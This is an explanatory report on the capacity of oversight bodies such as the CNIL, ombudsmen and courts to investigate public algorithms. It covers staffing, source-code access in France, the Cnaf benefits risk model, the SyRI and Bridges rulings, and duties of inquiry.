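In January 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced an AI department of five lawyers and engineers. According to CNIL (2023), the department would help colleagues investigate complaints and decide on corrective measures when a breach involved AI. It would also write guidance, help answer the government's requests for advice, run experiments and prepare for the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems.

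Mixing engineers and lawyers makes sense for the cases described so far. An engineer could have explained what a row in the Dutch childcare benefits scorecard did, but a lawyer had to compare the points with the eligibility rules.

Three years later the department had six people, according to CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). It is part of a technology directorate that also includes a laboratory and a team of general technology experts. That directorate employs about 33 people, or 11% of the authority's staff, and the directorate for inspections and sanctions employs about 55. The whole authority had 303 posts and a budget of €30.2 million in 2025, up from the 298 staff and €28.2 million reported in CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024*.

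The CNIL spent €25.3 million on payroll in 2025, or roughly €83,500 per post. At that average, a technical unit of six would cost about €500,000 a year, and experienced engineers may cost more. A large authority can afford this, but the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions, has 75 permanent posts and would have to assign 8% of them to the unit. The Dutch National Ombudsman opened only seven new investigations in 2025, so a specialist there might wait months for a case about software.

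The six people at the CNIL also do work other than investigations. In her foreword to the annual report, the authority's president, Marie-Laure Denis, gave the many practical guides for organisations as the main example of the department's work. The government has chosen the CNIL to supervise many high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, including those used in recruitment, migration and policing, though Parliament had yet to confirm this role when the report appeared in May 2026. Denis wrote that the department would need more people.

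Some of the CNIL's decision-makers also have technical knowledge. Its board of 18 includes a research director from Inria, the national computer science institute, who is responsible for AI, and a researcher from CNRS, the national research centre, who covers cybersecurity and new technology. Technical knowledge at this level can matter as much as the number of engineers. In the Robodebt investigation, the Australian Ombudsman's staff understood the scheme correctly, but the acting Ombudsman published a report that left out their conclusion.

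The Dutch data protection authority also set up a department in January 2023, but this one, the algorithm coordination department, looks for risks that cut across sectors and helps the country's many regulators interpret the rules consistently. The government gave it €1 million for the first year and planned to raise this to €3.6 million a year by 2026. The department publishes regular reports on algorithmic risks in the Netherlands, including the one that described local overseers as short of expertise. A coordinating unit can tell an ombudsman which systems deserve attention, but the ombudsman still needs someone to examine them.

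A large regulator can have few technical staff. In 2020, the UK Information Commissioner's Office was Europe's largest data protection authority, but the browser company Brave concluded that only about 20 of its 680 staff (3%) worked on technological privacy problems. The office has since expanded its technology work, so the count is out of date. Brave also used its own definition of a specialist, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 33 people in the CNIL's technology directorate.

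A small unit is vulnerable to departures. The CNIL reports that 59% of its staff arrived between 2020 and 2025, which means about 124 people were there before 2020. It had 215 full-time posts in 2019, so roughly 90 of those people, or four in ten, left within six years. The Dutch nationality case took more than four and a half years from the first tip to the fine. At the CNIL's rate of departures, about a third of a team would leave during an investigation that long, or two people in a unit of six. These are estimates for the whole staff, and engineers may leave at a different rate from lawyers.

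### Training existing investigators

Many of the checks in the earlier cases, such as counting the Robodebt debts raised without payslips, needed very little technical skill. An investigator who has learned that risk models have scorecards, versions and training data can ask for all three in the first letter.

Even a free course takes time away from casework. If 20 investigators each spend a week on it, the office loses 20 weeks of one person's work. They may forget much of what they learned before they get a case about software, and new colleagues will need the course too.

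Some authorities have to recruit generalists through civil-service competitions. Their officials told FRA that they had to train these recruits on the job, which made the work slower and worse. Interviewees also said that electronic evidence was difficult to assess. A short course can teach an investigator to ask for a log file, but it may take a specialist to tell whether someone has altered it.

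Training caseworkers helps most at the start of an investigation, when they have to recognise that software may be involved, request the right records and notice an evasive answer. A trained caseworker also makes better use of a statistician, because they can replace a vague question like "Is this model fair?" with one that data can answer, such as "Did staff check parents without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch parents with the same income?"

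### Pools shared between regulators

France's Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) is a central team that other public bodies can call on. Its data scientists and developers analyse data, write code and audit algorithms. At first it worked for ministries and a few regulators. In late 2021 parliament let independent authorities use it too, including the CNIL and the Defender of Rights, according to PEReN's report for 2022.

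Under an agreement with PEReN, France's competition regulator can ask for help with an investigation or study of digital platforms, and PEReN's staff examine the data, source code or algorithms involved (Autorité de la concurrence, 2021). The regulator can also appoint a PEReN specialist as an external rapporteur. Rapporteurs conduct the regulator's investigations, so the specialist can help decide what to ask the company for. An expert who receives the file only at the end may find that useful data are missing.

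PEReN also develops tools to test platforms without the companies' cooperation. For instance, an investigator could create two accounts that differ only in the user's age and compare what a platform shows them. Such tests cannot fully explain how the algorithm works, but the company does not know it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed routine emissions tests because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran, and a company could similarly make its platform behave better for a known inspector. A decree by the French prime minister specified how PEReN may automatically collect public data from platforms for its experiments and research.

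The pool is less independent than the authorities it helps. According to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023*, the pool is under the joint authority of the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. This matters little when the CNIL investigates a foreign social media company. But if the Defender of Rights investigated software that one of these ministries used, the experts would report to the minister whose officials were under investigation. The Defender could reduce the risk by setting the questions herself, keeping control of the evidence and having an outside academic check the analysis.

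The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has a Support Pool of Experts. A national authority proposes a project, and the board contracts an outside specialist or brings in staff from other authorities. Everyone can reuse much of what the projects produce. One project produced a tool that inspectors use to record which cookies and trackers a website places on a visitor's device. At the request of the Greek authority, two outside experts wrote courses on AI and data protection, one for lawyers and one for technical staff. Such resources help an authority with a single engineer a great deal, but they do not replace someone who can spend three months on one company's model.

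In the UK, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum connects the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and financial services. The forum has no investigative powers. Each member keeps its own cases and shares its knowledge with the others. In 2021 the competition regulator began investigating Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. Advertisers use these small files to track people across websites, so removing them could protect privacy but also give Google an advantage over other advertising companies. The competition regulator ran the case with privacy advice from the Information Commissioner's staff, and accepted binding commitments from Google in February 2022.

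Sharing technical staff is useful when two regulators each understand half of the problem. It is less useful when all the regulators involved lack the same skill, since none of them can lend it. Regulators also have their own deadlines, so an engineer whom two of them want in the same week will usually go to the one that employs her.

A pool makes most sense for bodies that rarely investigate software. Suppose ten ombudsmen each have one such case a year, and each case needs a data scientist for five weeks. Together they have about a year's work for one person. But one person cannot handle three urgent cases at once, so the offices would need rules on whose case comes first. If a ministry decided the order, it could delay an investigation into itself without refusing to help.

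### Contractors and outside researchers

Oversight bodies can often get a rare skill most quickly from outsiders. Outsiders did most of the statistical work in the Dutch student grant case, and the New South Wales Ombudsman relied on barristers and university researchers. French campaigners have analysed the source code of a benefits model without an oversight body commissioning them.

A regulator may have little money for technical expertise. In 2025, the CNIL had €4.2 million for running costs and investment. It had to spend more than 87% of that on fixed expenses, which left around €500,000 for new projects, about what its six AI specialists cost in a year. A single large audit by a consultancy could use up much of that €500,000.

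Oversight bodies also need to check outsiders for conflicts of interest. A consultancy may hope for future contracts from the ministry it is auditing, and a university may depend on the ministry for research data. Researchers may also have to follow their own institutions' rules, such as the university ethics rules that kept the New South Wales survey voluntary.

Before an outside expert leaves, the oversight body should have the analysis code, a description of the data and a record of the analytical choices. Suppose a contractor finds that a model selected one group twice as often as another, and a year later the agency replies that the contractor wrongly counted withdrawn applications. Another analyst who has the code can remove those applications and rerun the comparison in an afternoon. If the oversight body kept only the final report, it may have to pay for the whole study again.

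The UK Information Commissioner's Office employed Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, as a research fellow for two years to develop a way of auditing AI systems, and it published guidance on AI and data protection in 2020. When a fellowship ends, the office can no longer consult the fellow, but its staff can keep using the written method.

### Ombudsmen's own use of AI

An ombudsman's office may use AI in its own work and still be unable to investigate how other organisations use it. The European Ombudsman plans to strengthen the office's AI capacity in 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The office has hired an AI officer, set up a taskforce across its departments and begun a pilot with GPT@EC, a general-purpose AI system that the European Commission developed for EU institutions.

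In the pilot, staff use the system to improve drafts, research laws and summarise long documents that arrive with complaints or during inquiries. They may not use it to decide whether a complaint is admissible, rank complaints or determine outcomes, and they must check everything it produces. Summaries could help investigators find the important emails in a large file. The listed uses also include coding support for the office's IT projects, but not analysing another institution's software. The same kind of tool could help an investigator write the code for a bias test, as long as someone in the office can tell whether the test is correct.

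Using the Commission's system makes the Ombudsman dependent on an institution that is the subject of many of the complaints it investigates. A service agreement bars Commission staff from seeing the Ombudsman's drafts and case information without authorisation, but the Ombudsman would still need technical knowledge of its own to check that the Commission complies.

In October 2026 Europe's ombudsmen adopted a common approach to technology in the European Ombudsman's *The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions* (2026). The code covers how ombudsmen themselves should use technology, including AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe’s ombudsmen mark 30 years with focus on tech, climate, rights* (2026). An office could follow it without having anyone who can read a scorecard.

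One European Ombudsman inquiry concerns how the Commission oversees the private bodies that write technical standards for the AI Act. Two others look at outside experts who use AI to assess bids for EU funding and at possible gaps between the AI Act and its code of practice, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. In an earlier inquiry into the Commission's own use of AI, the Ombudsman proposed training for the officials who oversee it.

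Lawyers can do much of this work with documents and interviews. In the standards inquiry, the Ombudsman asked who sits in the group that drafts the standards, which transparency rules apply and how the Commission monitors the process. Nobody has to test a model to answer those questions. An ombudsman without engineers can therefore investigate how officials bought, approved and supervised an AI system, and may find serious faults. Determining whether the system treats people fairly requires other evidence.

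### Whether pay is the main obstacle

Regulators often blame their lack of technical staff on salaries. Several officials FRA interviewed said they struggled to recruit lawyers and IT experts because they had to compete with private companies. In December 2023, the European Data Protection Board wrote that its members' financial resources could not match those of the private sector. FRA recommended adequate pay to prevent frequent turnover, but it did not check the interviewees' statements, and this evidence does not show how many candidates turned down a job because of the salary.

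The CNIL's accounts show that in 2025 it left about €700,000 of its payroll budget unspent and filled 97% of its authorised posts. It attributed the vacancies to the time it takes to recruit and to normal turnover, in a tight labour market. Higher pay might have filled some of those posts sooner, and the CNIL has raised individual bonuses, particularly for specialised staff. But filling every vacancy for the whole year would have added only about nine people.

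The number of posts the state allows was a tighter limit. The CNIL had expected ten new posts in 2025 and got six. Three went to complaints, inspections and sanctions, two to the general secretariat and one to public information, so the technology directorate got none. For 2026 the CNIL got no new posts, although some members of parliament had proposed at least 40 in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. The CNIL cannot pay for more posts from its fines, which came to almost €487 million in 2025, because the money goes to the state.

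Handling complaints takes up much of the time of authorities' existing staff. The CNIL received 20,150 complaints in 2025 and dealt with 18,123, so its backlog grew by about 2,000. Under the GDPR, an authority has to handle every complaint, including trivial ones. Some of FRA's interviewees said this left their authority unable to open investigations on its own initiative. One official reported that complaints had risen by 80% in two years. An authority in that position might reasonably hire another caseworker before an engineer, even if an excellent engineer would accept the same salary.

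AI is now adding to this work. The European Ombudsman handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, partly because chatbots had told people about the office. Many were misdirected, and inadmissible complaints rose by 86%. In October the office began replying to emailed complaints with a standard message and a link to its online form, which guides people through what the Ombudsman can investigate. About 67% of complaints fell outside the office's remit from January to October, compared with 47% in November and December. The form cost far less than hiring a team of caseworkers, and staff could spend the time it saves on inquiries.

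New duties also use up added funding. The European Commission's first review of the GDPR found that data protection authorities' combined staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49%, but most of FRA's interviewees still considered their resources inadequate. They pointed to extra tasks under other EU laws, such as supervising large migration databases. FRA found that newer authorities and those in smaller countries were generally worse off. An authority in a small country receives fewer complaints, but it may face the same multinational companies and equally complicated software.

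Pay is thus one obstacle among several, and for the CNIL probably not the largest. It may matter more when hiring the few people who can test the most advanced models, because AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, also want to hire them. To test a municipal fraud model for bias, an oversight body needs a competent statistician, and many universities and statistics offices employ one. Authorities could learn more about their own difficulties by recording why candidates decline offers and specialists resign. If most specialists leave for higher salaries, the authority has a case for a special pay scale, but a raise will do little to keep those who leave because they spend their days answering routine complaints.

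## Access to source code and decision rules in France

In France, anyone can ask a public authority for the source code of its software. Campaigners and researchers can therefore do some of the technical work that an oversight body would otherwise have to pay for. They have used this right to obtain some of the code for two systems that affect millions of people, one for university admissions and one for checking family benefits. Each time, authorities withheld the settings or the version that mattered most.

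### Duties to publish and explain

The right grew out of a researcher's request for the program that calculates French income tax. In January 2015 the commission on access to administrative documents, known as CADA, advised that source code counts as an administrative document, and a Paris court agreed the following year. Parliament wrote this into the Digital Republic Act of October 2016. The Act also gave authorities that use algorithms in decisions about individuals three duties:

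- They must state in the decision that they used an algorithm.
- If the person asks, they must explain in plain terms how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to that person, and what operations it performed.
- If they have at least 50 staff, they must publish the rules of their main algorithms online.

A person who obtains such an explanation can attach it to a complaint, so the ombudsman's caseworker knows which program to ask about. But authorities may withhold personal data, business secrets, and anything that would hinder the detection or prevention of offences. An authority that uses a fraud model can readily invoke the last of these exceptions.

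Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks the notice about the algorithm. This penalty does not apply when an official took part, as officials do in many benefit decisions. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the minister responsible how the family benefits agency was carrying out the duty to notify people.

If an authority refuses a request or ignores it for a month, the requester has to go to CADA before suing. CADA issues an opinion on whether the law requires disclosure. The authority can disregard that opinion, in which case the requester needs an order from an administrative court. CADA does not examine whether the software works or treats people fairly, so a successful requester still has to find someone who can read the code.

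### University admissions

Until 2017, school leavers applied to French universities through a system called Admission Post-Bac (APB). In 2016 Droits des lycéens, an association that defends pupils' rights, asked the education ministry for APB's code. CADA supported the request in June, and in October the ministry sent about twenty printed pages of code, which volunteers had to type into a computer before they could work with it. The pages covered the ranking of applicants for oversubscribed courses that could not select by grades, where APB used a lottery as a last resort. They did not include applicants' data, so nobody could use them to recalculate a real pupil's result.

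In September 2017 the CNIL, the data protection authority, gave the ministry notice to stop deciding on places by algorithm alone. The government replaced APB with Parcoursup in 2018. Under the new system, teaching staff rank the applicants to each course, and a national platform turns the rankings into offers. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a speaker described this type of system as matching supply with demand, like the software that allocates organs for transplant.

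The ministry published the national platform's code in May 2018. The code shows how the platform adjusts a ranking to meet a quota for scholarship holders, but it does not include the quota itself, which the regional education authority sets for each course.

The ranking by teaching staff matters more to most applicants, and it remained much harder to examine. A course may receive thousands of applications, so staff can use a tool that calculates a score from grades and other information, using weights they choose. Parliament protected this stage in the law that created Parcoursup, which lets universities satisfy the general duties on algorithms by telling applicants that they can ask for the criteria, how staff examined their application, and the academic reasons for the decision.

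In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, ruled on a separate law that allowed fully automated administrative decisions. It accepted such decisions on several conditions, including that the authority be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the case. The authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The ruling gave little help to Parcoursup applicants, because staff formally decided on the rankings.

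The Defender of Rights, then Jacques Toubon, also received complaints about Parcoursup. In December 2018 he issued a decision on the difficulties faced by disabled applicants. In January 2019 he recommended that the ministry make universities publish how they assessed applications, including any use of algorithms. He saw no conflict between publishing this information and keeping staff deliberations secret. He also warned that favouring or penalising applicants because of their school's location could amount to discrimination. He did not need to see any code to raise this problem, but he had no power to order the universities to disclose anything.

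The student union UNEF went to court instead. It had asked the University of the Antilles for its ranking algorithms and source code, and in February 2019 a tribunal in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order in June because Parliament had given access only to applicants, and only to information about their own cases.

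UNEF then challenged the law itself. On 3 April 2020 the Constitutional Council recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, which Parliament may limit for reasons of general interest. It accepted the secrecy of staff deliberations as such a reason, but held that denying access to everyone except applicants after the admissions round had ended restricted the right too much.

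| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Code of the national platform | Everyone |
| Knowledge expected of applicants and general criteria for a course | Everyone, before applying |
| Criteria and methods used for one application, and the academic reasons for the decision | The applicant, on request after the decision |
| Criteria the institution used, and how far it relied on algorithms | Everyone, after the admissions round |
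| Staff deliberations, and the code and exact settings of the local ranking tool | The institution may keep them secret |

An institution may publish the fourth item as a report, but must protect applicants' privacy. The Council did not require institutions to publish the weights, although changing them can reverse a ranking. Suppose a course lists mathematics and French as its criteria. One applicant has 16 out of 20 in mathematics and 10 in French, and another has 11 and 15. If mathematics counts for 70%, the first applicant ranks higher, by 14.2 to 12.2. If it counts for 30%, the second ranks higher, by 13.8 to 11.8. The published criteria would be the same in both cases. An ombudsman investigating a complaint about such a ranking would need that year's settings and the final list to see whether staff had changed the order the tool produced.

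### The family benefits risk model

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, oversees local offices that pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a statistical model helps staff choose some of the households to check by rating the risk that they have been overpaid. Other checks are random or follow from inconsistencies, such as a mismatch with tax data.

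The CNIL authorised the model in March 2010, but outsiders first saw some of its code 13 years later. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief from the digital rights group that leads the legal challenge to the model, lists the steps. Cnaf wrote to CADA about the group's request on 7 December 2022, and CADA gave its opinion eight days later. In March 2023 Cnaf released parts of the code for old versions. The campaigners drew up a list of the variables and weights used in 2010 and 2014. Cnaf withheld the version then in use, arguing that people could use it to get around checks.

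The group published its analysis on 27 November 2023. When the member of parliament Catherine Couturier raised the matter with the minister in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, she explained that the model gives each variable a coefficient. Anyone who has the coefficients can calculate scores for imaginary households and see what raises them. The campaigners found that scores rose with low income, unemployment, receipt of the minimum income benefit and high rent relative to income. They also rose for people who worked while receiving a disability benefit. This was sound evidence about the old versions, but Cnaf had since replaced them with a model from 2018, which it used until January 2026.

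On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the code of that model's successor, which consists of four programs. One scores the months in which Cnaf did not use its monthly income data system, which pre-fills income declarations. Another looks for corrections to the pre-filled data, a third scores the months in which Cnaf used the system, and the last combines the two scores.

Cnaf describes the effect of each characteristic with an odds ratio, which is the number by which the characteristic multiplies the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 raises the score, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it. The table shows some of the figures that La Quadrature du Net reproduces.

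| Characteristic | Without pre-filled data | With pre-filled data |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits averaging €200–1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits averaging over €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit averaging over €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income benefit in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
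| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An invented household with a starting risk of 5% has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. One partner does not work, and the household receives €800 a month in all, including €300 of in-work benefit. Without pre-filled data, the model multiplies the odds by 1.3, 1.5 and 2.7, which raises them to 0.277 and the risk to about 22%. For a household with the same starting risk that earns twice the minimum wage and has none of the other characteristics, the risk falls to 2.6%. An investigator can do these sums on a calculator, and could use the same method to work out why a complainant's score was high.

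The code also fills gaps in Cnaf's description of it. Cnaf's explanatory note lists having a student child among the characteristics that raise the score, but only the code shows that the child must be over 16. According to the campaigners, the note also does not specify whether income means one person's income or the whole household's. An investigator who relied on the note could calculate the wrong score.

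### The challenge before the Council of State

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Council of State to overturn the Cnaf director's refusal to abandon the model (La Quadrature du Net, *Application instituting proceedings*, 2024). They argue that the model discriminates and that Cnaf has not shown it to be effective enough to justify processing so much personal data.

Part of the case relies only on the code. French law prohibits discrimination on grounds including family situation and economic vulnerability, and the campaigners argue that using any such characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination. Cnaf replies that it cannot calculate benefits without information on income and family. The campaigners answer that using information to calculate a payment is different from using it to decide whom to check. The Dutch data protection authority drew the same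 distinction when it allowed the tax office to use nationality to determine eligibility but not to score risk.

The campaigners' answer to Cnaf on this point is convincing, but their wider argument would rule out almost any targeted check on family benefits. Cnaf has more chances to pay the wrong amount when a household receives more benefits or its income changes often. The court will probably have to consider whether Cnaf has a good enough reason for using each characteristic, which cannot be learned from the code.

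The parties also disagree about whether the score is a decision, which would bring it under the GDPR's strict rule on fully automated decisions. Cnaf says inspectors decide whether to open a check and do not see the scores directly. The campaigners rely on a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a German credit score as a decision. They also quote minutes from November 2025, which record that staff check households in the top 1% of scores almost without exception because their software lists files in order of score. This is strong evidence that the score largely determines who faces a check, even if inspectors do not see it directly.

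Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026, and the coalition expected a hearing that spring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The coalition wanted the Council of State to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Publishing the new code did not settle the dispute about the old model. The director's refusal dates from September 2024, when Cnaf was using the 2018 version. The campaigners asked for the 2018 code on 28 January 2026 and had no answer when they filed their brief two days later. They have asked the court to end the use of the new model from January 2026 onwards if it rejects their main claim. An agency that replaces its model during a long case can thus leave its opponents with strong evidence about a different version from the one in dispute.

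### The Defender of Rights' 2024 report

In November 2024, a month after the organisations went to court, Toubon's successor as Defender of Rights, Claire Hédon, published a report on algorithms and AI in public services. She examined officials' role in partly automated decisions and the explanations that people receive. Both issues had come up with Parcoursup, where a university can describe a decision as partly automated even if its staff did little more than adopt the tool's ranking unchanged.

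Hédon recommended that the law define what counts as real human involvement, so that an official has to do more than approve a result. She also wanted people to have a right to an explanation of any administrative decision made wholly or partly by an algorithm. An explanation would help most complainants more than source code would, because it would concern their own case and few of them could read the code.

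The recommendations bind neither Parliament nor the authorities. However, La Quadrature du Net records that Hédon also submitted observations to the court in the family benefits case on 3 October 2025. The campaigners say she found no legitimate aim that could justify the model's effect on protected groups. Cnaf published its new code three months later, but it was also facing a lawsuit and repeated requests for the code, so it is hard to know how much Hédon's work contributed.

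Cnaf says it has also adopted a charter on algorithms and set up an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit recipients. In its April 2026 press pack, it called the new model more transparent. Some of the organisations suing Cnaf have seats on the ethics committee and received an internal study there of who gets high scores. Cnaf probably did not intend the committee to help the campaigners in this way.

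### When code is enough

Published code can be enough to support a finding when the fault lies in a rule. For example, an investigator with the formula for Robodebt's income averaging and the Australian statute could have shown, without any claimant data, that the two conflicted. Code can also prove that a model uses a prohibited characteristic, if the investigator has the version that was in use at the time.

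Source code is much weaker evidence of indirect effects than of direct ones. The campaigners' list of characteristics that raise the 2026 score does not include nationality or sex. Yet Cnaf's statisticians found in the October 2025 study that households headed by someone from outside the EU and single mothers were overrepresented among the highest 5% of scores. The study covered every household on benefits in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result. Someone reading the code could have suspected a link through income or family circumstances but could not have measured it.

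Cnaf told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. One possible objection is that the model prompts checks on far fewer than 5% of households. In 2021 staff carried out 254,158 such checks, equal to about 1.9% of households. The campaigners reply that almost all of these households fall within the top 5%, and that the disparities are very unlikely to disappear among them. They are probably right, but Cnaf could settle the question by repeating the comparison for the households that staff checked.

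It is harder to establish whether the groups with high scores really receive more overpayments. Cnaf argues that the model focuses on low-income households "by construction", and that random selection would also put more pressure on some groups than others. A bias test based on random checks could measure how often Cnaf overpays each group. Cnaf already carries out such checks, so it may have much of the necessary data. Its ethics committee noted in November 2025 that a debate about replacing targeted checks with random ones would be hard to avoid (Cnaf, 2025).

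Campaigners can ask for existing documents under disclosure law, but they cannot make Cnaf run a new analysis or give them individual households' files. The CNIL can demand the personal data it needs, and it has engineers in its AI department. The Defender of Rights can call on PEReN, the government's pool of data scientists. Either oversight body could use the published code to recalculate the scores of the households in the random checks and compare those scores with the overpayments staff found.

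## How courts decide cases about software they cannot inspect themselves

Judges rarely have programmers or statisticians on their staff and do not usually visit an agency to look at its software, so they decide from what the parties present. In disputes about software, they have used the same methods as in other fields of law. They ask which side has to prove its case, make the parties hand over documents, hear experts for both sides, and check whether a public body made proper inquiries before it acted.

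### The burden of proof in the SyRI case

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. It mattered greatly in the challenge to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities and other public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files and run them through a risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. If the model and a further check pointed to a raised risk, the minister sent those bodies a report on the person, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

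Several civil society groups sued the Dutch state in March 2018 over SyRI, its fraud detection system, and a trade union federation joined them. They described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning. The state replied that it used a simple decision tree to compare existing files. It said that each indicator of fraud added points, that rarer indicators added more, and that only cases above a cut-off counted as possible hits. The state would not disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour.

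In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court wrote that it could not tell whether the State's description of SyRI was correct. The groups challenging SyRI would probably have lost if they had needed to prove how it worked. But they relied on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life and requires a government to justify interfering with it, so the missing information counted against the State.

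The court accepted several of the State's other arguments. It agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some system of this kind, and that the groups had not shown that stricter checks on new applications would make one unnecessary. It also assumed, from what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but it was reviewing the law, which allowed deep learning.

The State could not show that the law behind SyRI protected people well enough. It had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and the judges saw a risk that the model would make links based on poverty or an immigration background. The judges could not assess whether anything offset that risk. Staff did check the results for false positives, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

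On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the rules on SyRI did not bind the organisations that had sued or the people they represented. The State did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of those organisations. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case.

The groups won largely because SyRI's models were secret. The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or that its scores were wrong, and they wrote that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. The models stayed secret after the ruling. The judges refused to order the State to disclose them, partly because the groups could seek them through a separate administrative procedure.

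The Hague District Court objected that outsiders could not see how the SyRI risk model worked and that the law contained no other safeguards to make up for this. No independent party reviewed a SyRI project in advance, and the data protection authority had only a general supervisory role afterwards. The ruling doesn't oblige governments to publish every risk model. A new law might survive a legal challenge if an oversight body examined each model in confidence, though that body would need staff who could understand the models.

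### The duty to inquire about bias

In 2017 and 2018 South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with watchlists. A man named Bridges challenged this in court. One of his arguments relied on the Equality Act 2010, under which public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This duty required the police to inform themselves about possible discrimination and consider it properly, but did not dictate what they decided.

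Bridges did not allege that the software was biased, and he could hardly have proved it. His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that such systems can make more mistakes with groups poorly represented in the training data. He could not say whether this one did, because the manufacturer, NEC, kept its training data secret. An NEC manager stated that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. The lower court had rejected the complaint because it found no firm evidence of bias.

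The Court of Appeal said in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) that this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make an authority look for such evidence. The court drew on earlier rulings that an authority must do this before and during a policy, cannot delegate the task, and must obtain relevant information it lacks.

The police did have a review in which one of their officers, Dominic Edgell, examined 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of the 102 for women. Nearly everyone involved was white. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges answered that he had the wrong statistics, because he did not know how many men and women had walked past the cameras, as the system almost immediately deleted the images of people who did not match.

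An invented crowd of 100,000 shows why this matters. Edgell counted 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women.

| Who walked past | Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 men and 40,000 women | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 80,000 men and 20,000 women | 0.16% | 0.42% |

The same alerts could have come from a system that treats men and women equally or from one that wrongly flags women more than twice as often as men. The court accepted that the police could not keep everyone's image to find out which, since deletion protected people's privacy, but it still held that the software needed testing. One way to test it would have been to send volunteers of known sex and ethnicity past the cameras.

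The police also pointed out that officers checked each match before stopping anyone. The Court of Appeal did not consider this enough, because people also misidentify faces and an officer's check does not supply the missing information about the software. The Department for Work and Pensions later gave a reason similar to the police's for not being concerned about disparities in its benefit fraud model. The judges found NEC's secrecy understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. An authority would therefore be wise to secure the right to test a product before signing the contract.

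Bridges won on this point although nobody had established whether the software was biased. The judges declined to choose between Jain and the NEC manager because a court in judicial review examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and settling such disputes is not its role. The duty covers only characteristics such as race and sex, so using software that is equally unreliable for everybody would not breach it. A police force that runs a proper test and considers the results can meet the duty and keep using the system.

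### AI recommendations that officials sign

A broader duty to inquire comes from a 1970s dispute about schools. The newly elected council of Tameside, in northern England, wanted to keep its grammar schools. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, and the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, so he ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools instead. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

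Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies the Tameside duty of reasonable inquiry to officials who act on AI recommendations. Suppose a housing officer reads a family's file, sees that an AI system recommends turning them away, and signs the refusal. In Huq's view, if the recommendation materially influenced the officer, the council should have known the facts in the file and also made reasonable inquiries into whether the system suits this kind of decision and how reliable it is. How far it must go depends on the statute and on how heavily its officers rely on the system.

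The argument fills a gap in British data protection law. Since 5 February 2026, people have had specific rights when an authority makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. They can get information about the decision, contest it and have a person look at it. The family has none of these rights if the officer played a meaningful part in the decision.

Commentators disagree about how strictly judges should review such inquiries. In a 2014 case the High Court held that an authority decides for itself what to look into, and that judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because an authority that relies heavily on a recommendation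 cannot decide rationally without knowing whether the system is reliable.

One advantage of Huq's version is that judges could adopt it in the next suitable case. But Craig's doubt is justified. Under a lenient test, a council might pass by citing an accuracy figure from the supplier's brochure, whereas the judges in Bridges refused to let the police rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The family must also find out that AI played a part in the decision before they can complain. If they win, the council usually has to decide again, and it may reach the same decision after reading a test report.

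### Error logs and opposing experts in the Horizon trial

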